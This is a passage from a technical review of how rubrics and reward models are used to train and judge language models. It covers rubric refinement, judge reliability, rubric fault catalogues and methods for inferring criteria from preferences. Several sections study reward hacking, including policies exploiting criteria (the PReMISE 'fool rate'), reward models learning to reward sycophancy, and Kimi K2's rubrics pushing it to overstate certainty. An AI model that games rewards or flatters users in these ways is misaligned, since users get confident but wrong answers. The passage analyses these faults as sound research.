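where $q(s)$ is the true quality of a response that scores $s$. The weight $w(s)$ rises with the score, and it rises more steeply when $\beta$ is small.

The table applies this formula to a reward that ranks all responses correctly, one that reverses the order of the better half, and one that reverses the order of the worse half.

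| $\beta$ | All correct | Better half reversed | Worse half reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58% | 56% | 57% |
| 0.2 | 81% | 63% | 79% |
| 0.1 | 90% | 60% | 90% |
| 0.02 | 98% | 52% | 98% |

The three rewards do about equally well with light training (the top of the table). As training gets heavier, reversing the worse half does almost no harm, but when the better half is reversed, the win rate rises and then falls, as true value does in the two-quality example.

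The assumption that reward is a function of true quality is strong, because it means that two equally good responses always get the same score. In the two-quality example, responses with $a=2$ and $a=8$ are equally good but get different rewards, so the formula doesn't apply. The general point still holds, because heavy training still concentrates on the responses that score highest.

Zhang and colleagues refine their rubrics before the policy's training begins. GPT-4.1 first writes a rubric from the prompt alone. They then collect responses from strong models, score them with the rubric and take the top two. GPT-4.1 looks for what distinguishes these two responses and adds or revises criteria to capture it. The process then repeats with the new rubric.

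One prompt described a girl with chills, double vision and pain near the eye. Two responses diagnosed a dangerous clot in a vein behind the eyes, and both scored 18 out of 20, but only one called for an urgent scan to confirm the diagnosis. The refined rubric added a criterion for the scan, among other changes, and the scores became 25 and 22 out of 27.

The researchers trained Qwen3-8B-Base on rubrics at different stages of refinement. GPT-4.1 then compared the resulting policies with Qwen3-8B, a stronger version of the same model.

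| Rubric | General prompts | Health | Finance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written from the prompt alone | 31.3% | 21.7% | 37.2% |
| Refined with one pair from a good model | 33.5% | 22.4% | 39.1% |
| Refined with one pair from a stronger model | 36.8% | 26.5% | 42.2% |
| Refined with four pairs from a stronger model | 38.7% | 31.4% | 48.9% |
| Refined with four pairs from varied strong models | 39.7% | 34.4% | 49.6% |

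GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and judged the results, so these win rates partly measure how well the rubrics captured its preferences. HealthBench scores are better evidence because physicians wrote the benchmark's criteria. The scores rose from 0.300 with the first rubric to 0.351 with the last.

Four varied pairs also raised the rubrics' agreement with GPT-4.1's preferences, from 40.3% to 47.9% when both responses were strong and from 66.2% to 69.8% when both were weaker. The figures for strong responses show how often a rubric fails to separate two of them. Although below 50%, they aren't necessarily worse than guessing, because ties counted as errors.

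In longer training runs on health and finance prompts, scores peaked early and then fell rapidly for policies trained on the initial rubrics or on rubrics refined with one pair. Scores stayed high much longer for policies trained on rubrics refined with several varied pairs, but they eventually fell too.

This method might not fix the imbalance that Mahmoud and colleagues found. When two excellent responses are compared, one often includes something the other lacks, like the scan. When Zhang and colleagues classified the changes from single pairs, 56.5% of the new penalties and prohibitions came from the weaker model's responses and 43.5% from the stronger model's. Refining a rubric with only the best responses could therefore leave it with few penalties for mistakes that those responses don't make.

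### How Kimi K2's criteria favour confidence

A criterion can also directly reward behaviour that harms an unlisted quality. *Kimi K2* (2025), Moonshot's technical report, acknowledges in an appendix that its rubrics "may favor responses that appear confident and assertive", even on ambiguous or subjective questions. As a result, K2 may sometimes overstate its certainty. Moonshot doesn't report how often this happens.

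According to the appendix, two features of the rubrics caused the problem. One is the preference for direct answers, which comes from the "clarity and relevance" criterion. Suppose a tenant asks, "Will I get my deposit back, yes or no?" The honest answer may depend on the lease and local law, but a plain "yes" fits the criterion better.

The other is a rule against hedging and disclaimers, such as "I might be wrong". This one is harder to trace, because neither of the two bans printed in the appendix, on opening praise and on self-justification, mentions hedging. The judge may have interpreted the second ban broadly, or Moonshot may have used wording that it didn't print. Either way, none of the printed core criteria rewards expressing the right amount of uncertainty, whereas UltraFeedback's honesty aspect does. Moonshot suggests that future versions could handle uncertainty in more detail.

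### Whether holistic rewards hold up longer

Holistic reward models trained on preferences fail under heavy optimisation too. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023) found this in both best-of-N sampling and reinforcement learning, and Zhang and colleagues cite several other studies that observed it. Such a model has no list of criteria, but its training data can still leave out a quality that matters. If every response in the preference pairs was reasonably brief, the labels would contain little information about how much brevity matters, and the model might give high scores to the very long responses that training later produces.

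The closest comparison is in an appendix to *Chasing the Tail*. Zhang and colleagues trained Bradley-Terry reward models on GPT-4.1's preferences and used them to train the same policy on the same health prompts.

| Reward | Win rate | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|
| Rubric written from the prompt alone | 21.7% | 0.300 |
| Preference model, trained on the policy's own responses | 26.8% | 0.304 |
| Preference model, trained on those and Gemini's responses | 30.7% | 0.303 |
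| Rubric refined with four varied pairs | 34.4% | 0.351 |

The refined rubric did best, but the preference models beat the unrefined one on win rate and roughly matched it on HealthBench. The comparison favours the rubrics in some ways. GPT-4.1 wrote them and GPT-4.1-mini applied them, while the preference models were built on the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and trained on only 5,000 or 10,000 pairs. The preference models also came from a different model family than the Qwen policy, and Malik and colleagues had found that this mismatch can make a reward model less useful in PPO training.

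These are final scores, so they can't show which kind of reward begins to degrade sooner. The long training runs in *Chasing the Tail* can't show this either, because they covered only rubrics. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) notes that studies in this area use different base models, benchmarks and training methods, and that no standard benchmark yet exists for controlled comparison. A direct test would be to train one policy on each kind of reward until well past its peak, and score both along the way against a standard that neither reward had used. The answer might depend on the rubric, since some rubrics in the long runs failed much sooner than others.

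## Testing whether the chosen criteria are right

Training a policy on every candidate rubric would be slow and expensive, so designers usually rely on cheaper tests. They ask experts to review the criteria, measure how often the scores match human preferences, or remove one part and see what changes. These tests can easily miss an incomplete rubric, the fault that remained in Mahmoud and colleagues' medical runs even with a strong judge.

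### Expert agreement

Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues (2025) reviewed the criteria unusually carefully for *PRBench*, Scale AI's benchmark of legal and financial questions. They recruited 182 professionals to write 1,100 tasks, each with a rubric of 10 to 30 criteria weighted from −10 to 10. They asked for objective criteria that test one thing each, don't overlap, and together cover everything a perfect response needs. A second expert reviewed and edited the work, and an automated check screened for criteria that broke these instructions. Finally, experts who hadn't written the task marked each criterion "agree" or "disagree" based on whether it was well constructed, accurate and relevant. They agreed with 93.9% of the criteria.

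Expert agreement on PRBench's 19,356 criteria was 93.9%, so the remaining 6.1% comes to about 1,180 criteria, or roughly one per task. That is a good result for the criteria on the lists, but it doesn't show that the lists are complete. Deleting half of the criteria at random wouldn't change the expected agreement. Suppose a tenant asks how to recover a deposit, and the rubric rewards naming the landlord's deadline, explaining fair wear and tear, and suggesting a written demand. An expert could approve all three, even though none of them requires the response to ask where the tenant lives, which determines the deadline.

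One way to estimate what is missing is to have another expert write a list without seeing the first. Ecologists use the same idea to count animals they haven't caught. If the lists have $n_1$ and $n_2$ criteria, with $m$ in common, the estimated total is

$$\hat N=\frac{n_1 n_2}{m}$$

If one expert lists 16 criteria and another lists 15, with 10 in common, the estimated total is 24, so the first list is missing about eight. This estimate assumes that the experts think of criteria independently and that all criteria are equally easy to think of. Experts with similar training tend to think of the same things, so the true number is probably higher.

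Akyürek and colleagues also tested whether language models apply the criteria as experts do. Two experts and several models decided which criteria each response met on 101 tasks. The experts agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.589. Average agreement with the two experts was 0.603 for o4-mini and 0.535 for Claude Haiku 4.5. Akyürek and colleagues also report higher agreement on a related measure, macro F1, than HealthBench's developers found between their grader and physicians in 2025. These results support using a cheap model as the judge, but agreement could be just as high for a rubric full of irrelevant criteria.

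In *Are We Grading Properly?*, Dixit and Hosseini (2026) had five language models look for faults in the rubrics of HealthBench Professional, which is newer than HealthBench and has 525 conversations and 1,135 criteria by physicians. In 89.1% of conversations, most of the models flagged the rubric for omitting something the prompt required. Omissions are to be expected with about two criteria per conversation. But applying a criterion seems to be much easier than deciding whether it is a good one. The models often disagreed about which rubrics and criteria were faulty, with an average kappa between 0.08 and 0.30 depending on the type of fault, compared with 0.74 to 0.88 when they only had to decide whether a response met a criterion.

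### Whether the criteria measure different things

Even a complete list of criteria is of little use if the judge scores them all the same. The halo effect is the tendency for an overall impression, or one striking quality, to influence ratings of other qualities. A judge that gives a response a high score for confident prose may also rate it as accurate and complete, or may adjust the individual scores to fit its overall judgment, as Sadler's graders did.

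Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, looked for this in Arena-Hard Auto, a benchmark of 500 difficult chatbot requests. Four judges compared responses on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, then gave an overall verdict. Feuer and colleagues measured how well the criterion scores $f_{ij}$ predicted the overall verdict $o_i$ with the regression

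$$o_i=\beta_0+\sum_{j=1}^{5}\beta_j f_{ij}+\varepsilon_i$$

and with a version that added squares and products of the scores.

| Judge | Share of the variation in verdicts left unexplained |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 26.2% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 44.6% |
| QwQ-32B, with reasoning | 51.9% |
| QwQ-32B, without reasoning | 60.0–60.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, with reasoning | 70.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, without reasoning | 87.4–90.5% |

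Most pairs of criteria also had rank correlations above 0.93, so the five scores carried little more information than one.

*Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (2026) treats the unexplained share as bias from outside the rubric, but some of it may be random variation. The prompt also told the judges to consider how much each criterion mattered for the kind of request, and a regression with fixed weights can't capture weights that change between requests. Such changes can't explain much if the criterion scores are nearly identical, because any sensible weights would then give nearly the same total.

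A simple halo effect doesn't fit the DeepSeek results either. If one overall impression had determined every score, the scores on the criteria should have predicted the overall verdict well, but they didn't. Repeating the same judgments would at least show how much of the gap between the criterion scores and the verdict is random.

High correlations between scores on different criteria don't prove a halo effect, since good responses are often good in several ways. A designer can test for the effect with responses written to be strong in one respect and weak in another, such as a clear explanation that is false.

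The judge's prompt can also greatly affect how strongly scores on different criteria correlate. In *RubricOpt* (2026), an older prompt produced only four different combinations of scores across 288 responses, and at least two of the criteria had a correlation of 1.00. A newer prompt asked for two strengths and two weaknesses before any scores. With it, the highest correlation between criteria across 108,685 responses was 0.36 and the average was 0.20. The lower correlations are encouraging, although random scores would be uncorrelated too.

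A benchmark's final ranking can hide a weak link between its individual verdicts and its criteria. Arena-Hard Auto converts its verdicts into ratings like those of chess players, and the criterion scores explained almost all the variation in those ratings. But the ratings combine verdicts on hundreds of requests, so they can look orderly even when the individual verdicts, which are what training uses, have little to do with the criteria.

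### Stable scores and changing standards

Statistics from educational testing offer a way to check consistency without knowing the right verdicts. One common measure of internal consistency, for $K$ criteria with an average correlation of $\bar\rho$, is

$$\frac{K\bar\rho}{1+(K-1)\bar\rho}$$

Five criteria with correlations of 0.93 would get 0.985, so a judge that copied one impression five times would look almost perfectly reliable.

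*Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026) shows that such measures also depend on the responses being graded. Claude Haiku 4.5 graded short science answers against ten-item checklists for which the correct verdicts were known. A closely related coefficient was 0.522 for Claude's verdicts and 0.523 for the correct ones. In simulations with the error rate fixed at Claude's 4.72%, the coefficient ranged from 0.01 to 0.68 depending on how much the answers varied in quality.

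The correct verdicts were much more informative. Claude accepted 10.4% of the items that were absent and rejected only 0.1% of those that were present, so it was too lenient. Five of the 130 checklist items accounted for 25 of its 85 errors, so a designer would know which ones to rewrite. Feuer and colleagues had used an internal-consistency measure to compare judges on one benchmark. Zhu accepts that this measure removes the effect of the responses, but points out that a judge can still score higher by repeating the same kind of error.

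Repeating a judgment is another common check. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports that verdicts changed 13.6% of the time on average when the judge's sampling was random. For 28% of the questions, it took at least 15 trials to settle the verdict with 90% fidelity. Averaging over trials removes random changes, but *The Stability Trap* (2026) warns that a consistent verdict may still rest on invalid reasoning. The judges in *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) varied least on questions without a published rubric, but this was because they gave every answer about the same mark, which makes the marks of little use for training.

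Changing the instructions can also change the scores. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) tested ten reasoning models and found that when the models judged whether answers were correct, more detailed prompts reduced leniency by 28.9 percentage points. Switching models changed leniency by up to 56.1 points. Accuracy rarely changed much, so a designer who checked only accuracy could miss a large change in the judge's strictness.

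People's standards can change too. Shankar and colleagues (2024) described "criteria drift" in *Who Validates the Validators?*, a study of practitioners who were writing criteria and grading a model's outputs. The practitioners needed criteria to grade the outputs, but grading also changed their ideas of what the criteria should be. An expert who approves a list before reading any responses might therefore revise it afterwards. Labels from early and late in a grading session may also follow different standards, so some early examples are worth regrading once the list has settled.

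### Catalogues of rubric faults

A catalogue of faults gives reviewers more specific things to look for. Researchers at Snorkel AI published one in 2026, the Rubric Failure Taxonomy (RIFT), with eight types of fault. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (Aich, Qi and colleagues, 2026) presents the current version, which has nine.

| Fault | Example |
|---|---|
| Subjective language | "The summary is detailed enough" |
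| Ungrounded verification | "The totals are correct", with no totals supplied |
| Bundled requirements | One mark for being clear, accurate and concise |
| Missing criterion | The prompt asks for a subject line, but nothing checks for one |
| Rigid criterion | Credit for only one of several suitable programming tools |
| Redundant criteria | "Clear writing" and "easy to understand" |
| Hackable rubric | Marks for listing ten advantages, relevant or not |
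| Misaligned criterion | Academic references required in a haiku |
| Miscalibrated weights | The filename counts for more than the recommendation |

To build the catalogue, experts first criticised rubrics in their own words, and GPT-5.2 grouped the criticisms into possible types. Over four rounds and 85 rubrics, the experts revised these types when they found faults that didn't fit, which is a version of criteria drift.

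Aich and colleagues then damaged 60 expert-written rubrics in known ways, producing 720 faulty versions. A simple classifier identified which of eight faults each rubric had with 75.0% accuracy, using 17 measurements such as how relevant or repetitive the criteria were. Claude Opus 4.8 read the rubric and the task and was 56.7% accurate. The comparison favours the classifier because its measurements showed how the rubric had changed from the undamaged original, which Claude didn't see and a designer wouldn't have.

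Claude also recognised only 18% of the undamaged rubrics as sound. Models may therefore report too many faults, which is a reason for caution about the 89.1% figure for HealthBench Professional, though different models produced it. The relevance score also has a weakness, because merging several criteria into one raised a rubric's average score but made the rubric worse. An automatic rubric writer rewarded for relevance would learn to bundle criteria.

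To check the weights, Aich and colleagues used an old measure of expert opinion. If $n_e$ of $N$ experts call a criterion essential, its content validity ratio is

$$\mathrm{CVR}=\frac{n_e-N/2}{N/2}$$

which runs from −1 to 1. In 10 of the 48 rubrics they could score, criteria with lower ratios tended to have higher weights. However, GPT-5.5 played all five "experts", while real experts had written the rubrics, so the original weights may sometimes have been right.

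To test how much it matters when one criterion bundles several requirements, Dixit and Hosseini split the requirements into separate criteria and had the same judge grade the same responses again. Suppose a criterion gives 8 points for mentioning at least one of four warnings. A response with one warning gets all 8, but would get only 2 if each warning were a separate 2-point criterion. If the original criterion instead requires all four warnings, a response with three gets 0 points before the split and 6 after.

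On the affected conversations in HealthBench Professional, splitting "at least one" criteria lowered scores by 8.2 to 15.9 points, and splitting "all" criteria raised them by 18.9 points. The ranking of six models stayed the same. Bundling several requirements into one criterion may matter more in training, where partial credit can give a higher reward to the failed response that came closest. Splitting isn't always an improvement, though, because a physician may have meant that any one warning was enough.

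### Agreement with human preferences

Besides inspecting a rubric, the main way to test it is to measure how accurately a judge using it predicts human preferences. In *PReMISE*, Roy, Pujari and colleagues (2026) combined this test with several others and compared their own rubrics with those from five existing methods. Four of these methods (Inverse CAI, Auto-Rubric, AutoRule and CritiQ) derive criteria from preference data, and the fifth, AgentEval, derives them from a task description.

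One test measured how easily a policy could exploit a criterion by having a model write responses meant to score highly while violating the criterion's purpose. The fool rate is the share of these attempts that scored at least 7 out of 10 and that another model confirmed as exploits. Agreement between judges is reported on a scale like kappa's.

| Source of the rubric | Accuracy on human preferences | Agreement between judges | Fool rate |
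|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse CAI | 67.5% | 0.56 | 52% |
| Auto-Rubric | 68.7% | 0.32 | 30% |
| AutoRule | 68.2% | 0.51 | 50% |
| CritiQ | 68.1% | 0.36 | 44% |
| AgentEval | 68.2% | 0.58 | 33% |
| PReMISE, first version | 65.0% | 0.53 | 46% |
| PReMISE, keeping criteria that favour preferred responses | 68.6% | 0.50 | 43% |
| PReMISE, rewritten to resist exploits | 64.9% | 0.52 | 36% |

Accuracy varied by less than 4 percentage points, while the fool rate varied by 22. Rewriting PReMISE's criteria lowered its fool rate by about 10 points but left accuracy almost unchanged, so a designer who measured only accuracy would have seen almost no benefit. Agreement between judges also didn't reliably show how easy the criteria were to exploit. Judges agreed about equally often on Inverse CAI and AgentEval, but Inverse CAI was much easier to exploit. The fool rates are approximate because human annotators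 accepted only 72.7% of the exploits that the checking model had confirmed.

Auto-Rubric had the highest accuracy, but fewer than one of its 20 criteria applied to a typical UltraFeedback prompt, so most of that accuracy presumably came from the judge's own preferences. With the smallest of three judges, PReMISE's preference-selected criteria even did worse than no rubric.

Accuracy also depends on whose preferences are used as labels. *Style Outweighs Substance*, an older comparison by Feuer et al., found that language-model judges' preferences didn't correlate with concrete measures of safety, knowledge and instruction-following. A rubric that matches such a judge's choices may only reproduce the judge's preference for a certain style.

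### Removing criteria and training on the rest

Removing part of the rubric should show how much of the accuracy comes from the judge and the rest of the rubric. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* describes such a test on questions with official answers. Removing the criteria and score levels made no measurable difference as long as the judge still had the official answer, but most open-ended requests have no official answer.

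Removing one criterion at a time can mislead when criteria overlap. If a rubric has both "avoids jargon" and "uses familiar words", removing either may change nothing, while removing both makes the scores for the blockchain request much worse. The designer should also test removing related criteria together.

The result also depends on the responses used in the test. Kimi K2's ban on opening praise would seem useless if none of the responses opened with praise, but it could matter once training starts to produce responses that do. If accuracy falls when the designer removes "thorough", the criterion may only have been matching labellers' preference for long answers.

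Only a training run can show how a policy responds to a set of criteria, but the outcome also depends on the judge, the training algorithm and the starting policy. Malik and colleagues found that reward models with very different benchmark scores produced about equally good policies, so two rubrics can give similar results without being equally good. One run per rubric isn't enough to separate the rubrics' effects from chance.

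Measuring the trained policy is also difficult. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) estimates that the smallest difference several judged benchmarks can reliably detect is 0.41 to 1.24 points on a scale from 0 to 5, while the median improvement in the published results it collected was 0.28. It attributes the limit to scoring responses separately, so asking judges which of two responses is better may help. The judge should also come from outside the training process. *When the LLM Judge Is Also a System Component* warns that a test stops being meaningful once systems learn to imitate the judge that grades them.

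### How a good result can mislead

The labels used to test a rubric may have been produced with the same criteria. Suppose GPT-4 chooses between responses by UltraFeedback's four aspects, and a designer tests a rubric containing those aspects on GPT-4's choices. High accuracy would show that a judge using the rubric can reproduce GPT-4's procedure, but users might care just as much about something the rubric leaves out. The labels should therefore come from people who haven't seen any of the rubrics.

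A designer may also have tuned the list on the test. Imagine 20 rubrics that are all right 70% of the time, tested on 500 preference pairs. The standard error of each result is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.7\times0.3}{500}}\approx 2.0\text{ percentage points}$$

If the errors were independent, the best of the 20 rubrics would score nearly 4 points too high on average. Using the same pairs for every rubric makes the errors more alike and reduces this effect, but the best rubric still needs to be tested on new pairs. Roy and colleagues kept 3,000 pairs separate from the 1,000 they used to find criteria. This guards against tuning the criteria to particular pairs, but because both sets came from the same source, it doesn't show whether the criteria work on other kinds of data.

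Many comparisons don't isolate the effect of the criteria. A new system that beats a single holistic verdict might combine a rubric with a stronger judge, more reasoning and several votes. The form of the judgment can also matter. In Roy and colleagues' results, the smallest judge using CritiQ's rubrics was right 64.8% of the time when it gave one verdict and 67.5% when it scored each criterion first. Some of that gap may reflect different samples, but it is larger than most of the differences between sources in the table.

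### A sufficient test

To find out whether the chosen criteria are better than the alternatives, a designer should compare them with several sets written by independent authors. The authors should have the same information and time, and shouldn't see each other's lists. The designer should then test every set with the same judge, instructions, weighting method and number of model calls.

The comparison also needs a set of irrelevant criteria, such as "mentions a season", with the same number of items and about the same length. If that set does better than no criteria, the extra reasoning or the format is helping. If the chosen criteria do no better than the irrelevant ones, there is no evidence that their content matters. The condition without criteria is still necessary, because an irrelevant list might confuse the judge and make any sensible list look good by comparison. Aich and colleagues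 use a related control, mixing a rubric's criteria with generic ones and ones from neighbouring fields, but they check only whether simulated experts rate the rubric's own criteria as more relevant.

Suppose the irrelevant set scores 64%, five rival sets by other authors score 66%, 67%, 68%, 69% and 70%, and the chosen set scores 69%. The chosen criteria clearly contribute something, but another competent author might well have written an equally good set. More preference pairs would make each score more precise, but estimating how much authors differ also requires enough rival sets.

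For two sets tested on the same pairs, the number of pairs needed for an 80% chance of detecting a true difference $d$ at the usual 5% threshold is roughly

$$n\approx\frac{7.84\,q}{d^2}$$

where $q$ is the share of pairs on which the two sets choose different winners. If $q$ is 20%, a difference of 3 percentage points takes about 1,740 pairs and a difference of 1 point takes about 15,700.

Some of those pairs should come from types of task that none of the designers saw while writing the criteria. A designer who wrote criteria for advice and explanations could test them on summaries and complaint letters. If the chosen set beats the alternatives only on familiar tasks, it may still be useful there, but designers shouldn't call it universal.

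The last part of the test is to train a policy on each set of criteria, repeating the run with different random seeds and continuing well past the point where quality first peaks. People who haven't seen the criteria should compare the policies' responses side by side and say what is wrong with the losing ones. Their complaints can reveal a criterion that the designers missed. Roy and colleagues leave training with their rubrics to future work. Aich and colleagues propose a smaller experiment as their next step, in which they would train policies on sound and deliberately damaged rubrics and compare what the policies learn.

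## Learning criteria from preference data

The rubrics in such a comparison all start from somebody's idea of a good response. Designers can also infer criteria from the responses people have chosen. Go and colleagues did part of this when they fitted weights to preference pairs, but they still chose the features by hand.

### What a scorer learns when nobody states the criteria

Preference labels don't record why people preferred a response, so a scalar reward model can learn to reward any feature the preferred responses tend to share, even one that merely accompanied something people valued. In *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models*, Sodhi, Li and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) warn that reward models can pick up superficial style preferences and learn to reward sycophancy (flattery and excessive agreement).

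Suppose a user writes, "My sourdough didn't rise because the kitchen was too bright. What should I do?" One reply agrees and gives a plan for keeping the dough in the dark. The other explains that light makes little difference and asks how warm the kitchen was. If labellers often prefer replies that agree with the user, the reward model will learn to score the first reply higher, even though nobody wrote agreement into the criteria.

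Some labels may not reflect a preference. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) describes an annotator who rated the greeting "How can I help you today?" 10, 50 and 100. Other ratings depend on which criterion comes to mind. A balanced answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model received both 87 and 54, and either rating is defensible because people can see the balance as fair or evasive. If the same criterion, such as how confident a reply sounds, comes to mind for most labellers, the reward model will probably learn it as a real preference.

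### Recovering principles from choices

Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, gave an early statement of how to put such standards into words. They reverse Constitutional AI by starting with the choices and looking for a constitution $c$, a list of at most $n$ principles, that best reproduces them:

$$\max_c\ \text{agreement}\big(p_o,\,p_M(c)\big)\quad\text{subject to } |c|\le n$$

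Here $p_o$ is the set of original choices, $p_M(c)$ is the set of choices language model $M$ makes when it follows $c$, and agreement is the share of pairs on which the two sets match.

In their method, a language model reads each pair with its label and proposes principles that would explain the choice, such as "select the more polite output". A clustering algorithm groups similar principles, and the method keeps one from each group. The language model then applies each remaining principle to every pair, voting for one response or marking the principle as irrelevant. The method drops principles that apply to fewer than 10% of pairs or produce more incorrect votes than correct ones. It ranks the rest by correct votes minus incorrect ones and keeps the top $n$.

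Findeis and colleagues first tested their method on 30 preference pairs made from three arbitrary rules, which included preferring cats to dogs and lemon ice cream to raspberry. The recovered principles often came close to the original rules. Real preferences are a harder test because nobody knows the right list of principles. The researchers call their constitutions a "lossy" and non-unique compression of the data.

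### Imitating a reward model in words

Sodhi and colleagues look for the standard inside a trained reward model instead. Their method, Automated Rubric Grader Optimization (ARGO), trains a language model to write rubrics that make a fixed judge agree with the reward model. It repeats four steps:

1. The rubric writer produces several candidates, typically with criteria, descriptions and a scoring scheme.
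2. The judge applies each candidate to a set of response pairs, and a program measures how closely its preferences match the reward model's.
3. Reinforcement learning makes the writer more likely to produce rubrics like those that matched well.
4. A review of the latest attempts rewrites the writer's prompt, with feedback on what worked.

Suppose the reward model gives the first response a probability $p$ of being better, and the judge using rubric $R$ gives it $q_R$. ARGO looks for the rubric that minimises the average Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between them:

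$$\min_R\ \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}(p,q_R)\big],\qquad \mathrm{KL}(p,q_R)=p\log\frac{p}{q_R}+(1-p)\log\frac{1-p}{1-q_R}$$

The divergence is zero when the probabilities are equal. If $p$ is 0.8, the divergence is 0.03 for a judge at 0.7, 0.14 for a judge at 0.95 and 0.33 for a judge at 0.4. The judges at 0.7 and 0.95 pick the same winner, so they would score the same on accuracy. ARGO ranks the judge at 0.7 higher because its probability is closer to the reward model's.

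Sodhi and colleagues ran ARGO on reward models trained on the preferences of two groups. Population A resembled ordinary ChatGPT users, and Population B consisted of experts who knew more about OpenAI's policies. One of the best rubrics for each group had these priorities:

| | Population A | Population B |
|---|---|---|
| Listed first | Relevance and directness | Exactly the answer requested, with few extras |
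| Place of accuracy | Fourth of eight categories | Second of six |
| Unrequested suggestions | Welcome when appropriate | Penalised if they overshadow the request |
| User's premise | Accept it and sound confident | Avoid overclaiming, and ask one question if necessary |

Concrete deliverables such as code, lists and steps came second on Population A's list, ahead of accuracy, and were described as "highly valued even if minor inaccuracies". A judge using this rubric would probably choose the plan for keeping the sourdough in the dark. Sodhi and colleagues warn that training on such a reward could produce a policy that confidently delivers what users ask for but hallucinates more. But the groups also saw different prompts and responses, so differences in taste don't account for all of the contrast.

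ARGO also exposed a gap in a reward model for web pages. The learned rubric ranked content, layout and typography above usability, and the reward model gave a higher score to a better-looking page with broken buttons. The raters who supplied its training data were comparing the pages' appearance, so they may have answered their question correctly, but the developers would still need a separate check that the buttons work.

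Population B's rubrics became simpler during training. In the first 200 steps, they often had gates and caps, such as a maximum overall score of 3 for invented citations and 4 for replying in the wrong language. Rubrics from the next 400 steps used percentage weights, with 30% for fulfilling the task and 20% for accuracy. After that, most of the gates and weights disappeared, and the judge decided how to combine the criteria. Agreement with the reward model jumped during these changes.

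This fits the poor results that Huang and colleagues and Lv and colleagues got from strict rules. Sodhi and colleagues also describe the early gates as brittle and easy to misapply. But ARGO rewards imitation of an ordinary reward model, which has no explicit gates, so the result is weak evidence against using a gate for something like dangerous advice. The later rubrics are also less transparent, because a reader can't see how the judge trades off one criterion against another.

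### Which labels to learn from

For Population A, rubrics trained on the reward model's labels reached about 76% accuracy on new pairs, while rubrics trained on users' own choices reached about 64%. Sodhi and colleagues think the reward model smooths out noise in the users' choices and leaves a pattern that is easier to put into words.

There may be a simpler explanation. Elsewhere they define accuracy as agreement with the reward model. If they scored both sets of rubrics that way, only one set had been trained on the measure used to test it, and that set would probably have scored higher even if smoothing made no difference.

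In that case, neither figure measures agreement with people. If the reward model matches people's choices on 75% of pairs, a rubric that matches the reward model on 76% could match people on anywhere from 51% to 99%. If the two kinds of mismatch are independent, it would match people on 63%. Scoring both sets of rubrics on new human choices would show which labels are better to learn from.

The 76% figure is more useful for auditing the reward model, though the rubric still gets about a quarter of its verdicts wrong and could miss a bias that appears mainly in those cases. Sodhi and colleagues note that one rubric per domain may be too coarse when a domain includes both sales reports and legal documents.

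Some of what remains may be hard to put into words. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) compares stated metrics with a full model trained on the same labels. In some cases the metrics stop improving with more data while the full model's lead keeps growing, as with the constant error $V$ in the regression example. This partly supports Sadler's claim that written criteria can't capture every quality. But some of the labels are poor proxies for quality. Citation counts, for instance, measure attention, so the full model may be learning to predict attention while the metrics describe quality. The comparison also uses only one full-data training run per task.

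### Explaining one choice at a time

Auto-Rubric, one of the methods in Roy and colleagues' comparison, works directly from preference pairs. In *From Implicit Weights to Explicit Rubrics*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2025) have Qwen3-32B read a pair and its label and propose criteria that explain the choice. A judge then applies the criteria to the same pair. If the judge picks the wrong response, the model revises the criteria and tries again, up to ten times.

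On the human-labeled HelpSteer3 dataset, this raised the share of pairs that the criteria explained from 86.1% to 95.8%. The second figure is suspiciously high. If HelpSteer3's annotators disagreed even a fraction as often as those of some older preference datasets, Auto-Rubric must have produced justifications for many labels that another annotator would have reversed. A capable language model can usually generate a reason to prefer either response.

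The next stage reduces the pool of criteria to a compact, varied set. An embedding model turns each criterion into a vector, so that criteria with similar meanings point in similar directions. For a set of $m$ criteria whose vectors form the columns of $E$, the coding rate is

$$\mathcal{C}=\frac12\log\det\left(I+\frac{1}{\varepsilon^2 m}E^{\top}E\right)$$

With vectors of length 1 and $\varepsilon=0.5$, the value Xie and colleagues use, a single criterion has a coding rate of 0.80. Adding an unrelated criterion raises it to 1.10, while an exact duplicate leaves it at 0.80. The algorithm adds whichever criterion raises the rate most and stops when the gains become too small.

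The procedure stopped after 70 pairs with about 60 criteria, which a language model organised under five headings, including factual accuracy, compliance with requirements and clarity. Xie and colleagues conclude that a compact set of criteria governs human preferences. Stopping early doesn't establish this, because the coding rate measures how varied the criteria are, not how much each one matters. Dividing by $m$ also penalises larger sets. For example, adding a duplicate to the two unrelated criteria lowers the rate from 1.10 to 1.07. The procedure could therefore drop a rare but serious criterion because it is worded like a common one.

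### Checking Auto-Rubric's results

Xie and colleagues report that an eight-billion-parameter judge using these rubrics beats a Skywork scalar model of the same size trained on 26 million preference pairs.

| System | RewardBench 2 | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B judge, no rubric | 74.37% | 86.90% |
| Qwen3-8B judge, Inverse Constitutional AI | 79.73% | 88.24% |
| Qwen3-8B judge, Auto-Rubric | 80.91% | 88.28% |
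| Skywork scalar model built on Qwen3-8B | 78.20% | 82.60% |
| Skywork scalar model built on Llama-3.1-8B | 86.50% | 96.00% |

On RM-Bench, the judge outscored the Qwen-based scalar model by 4.3 points without a rubric, and Auto-Rubric added only another 1.4 points. The Llama-based scalar model outscored every version of the judge on both benchmarks.

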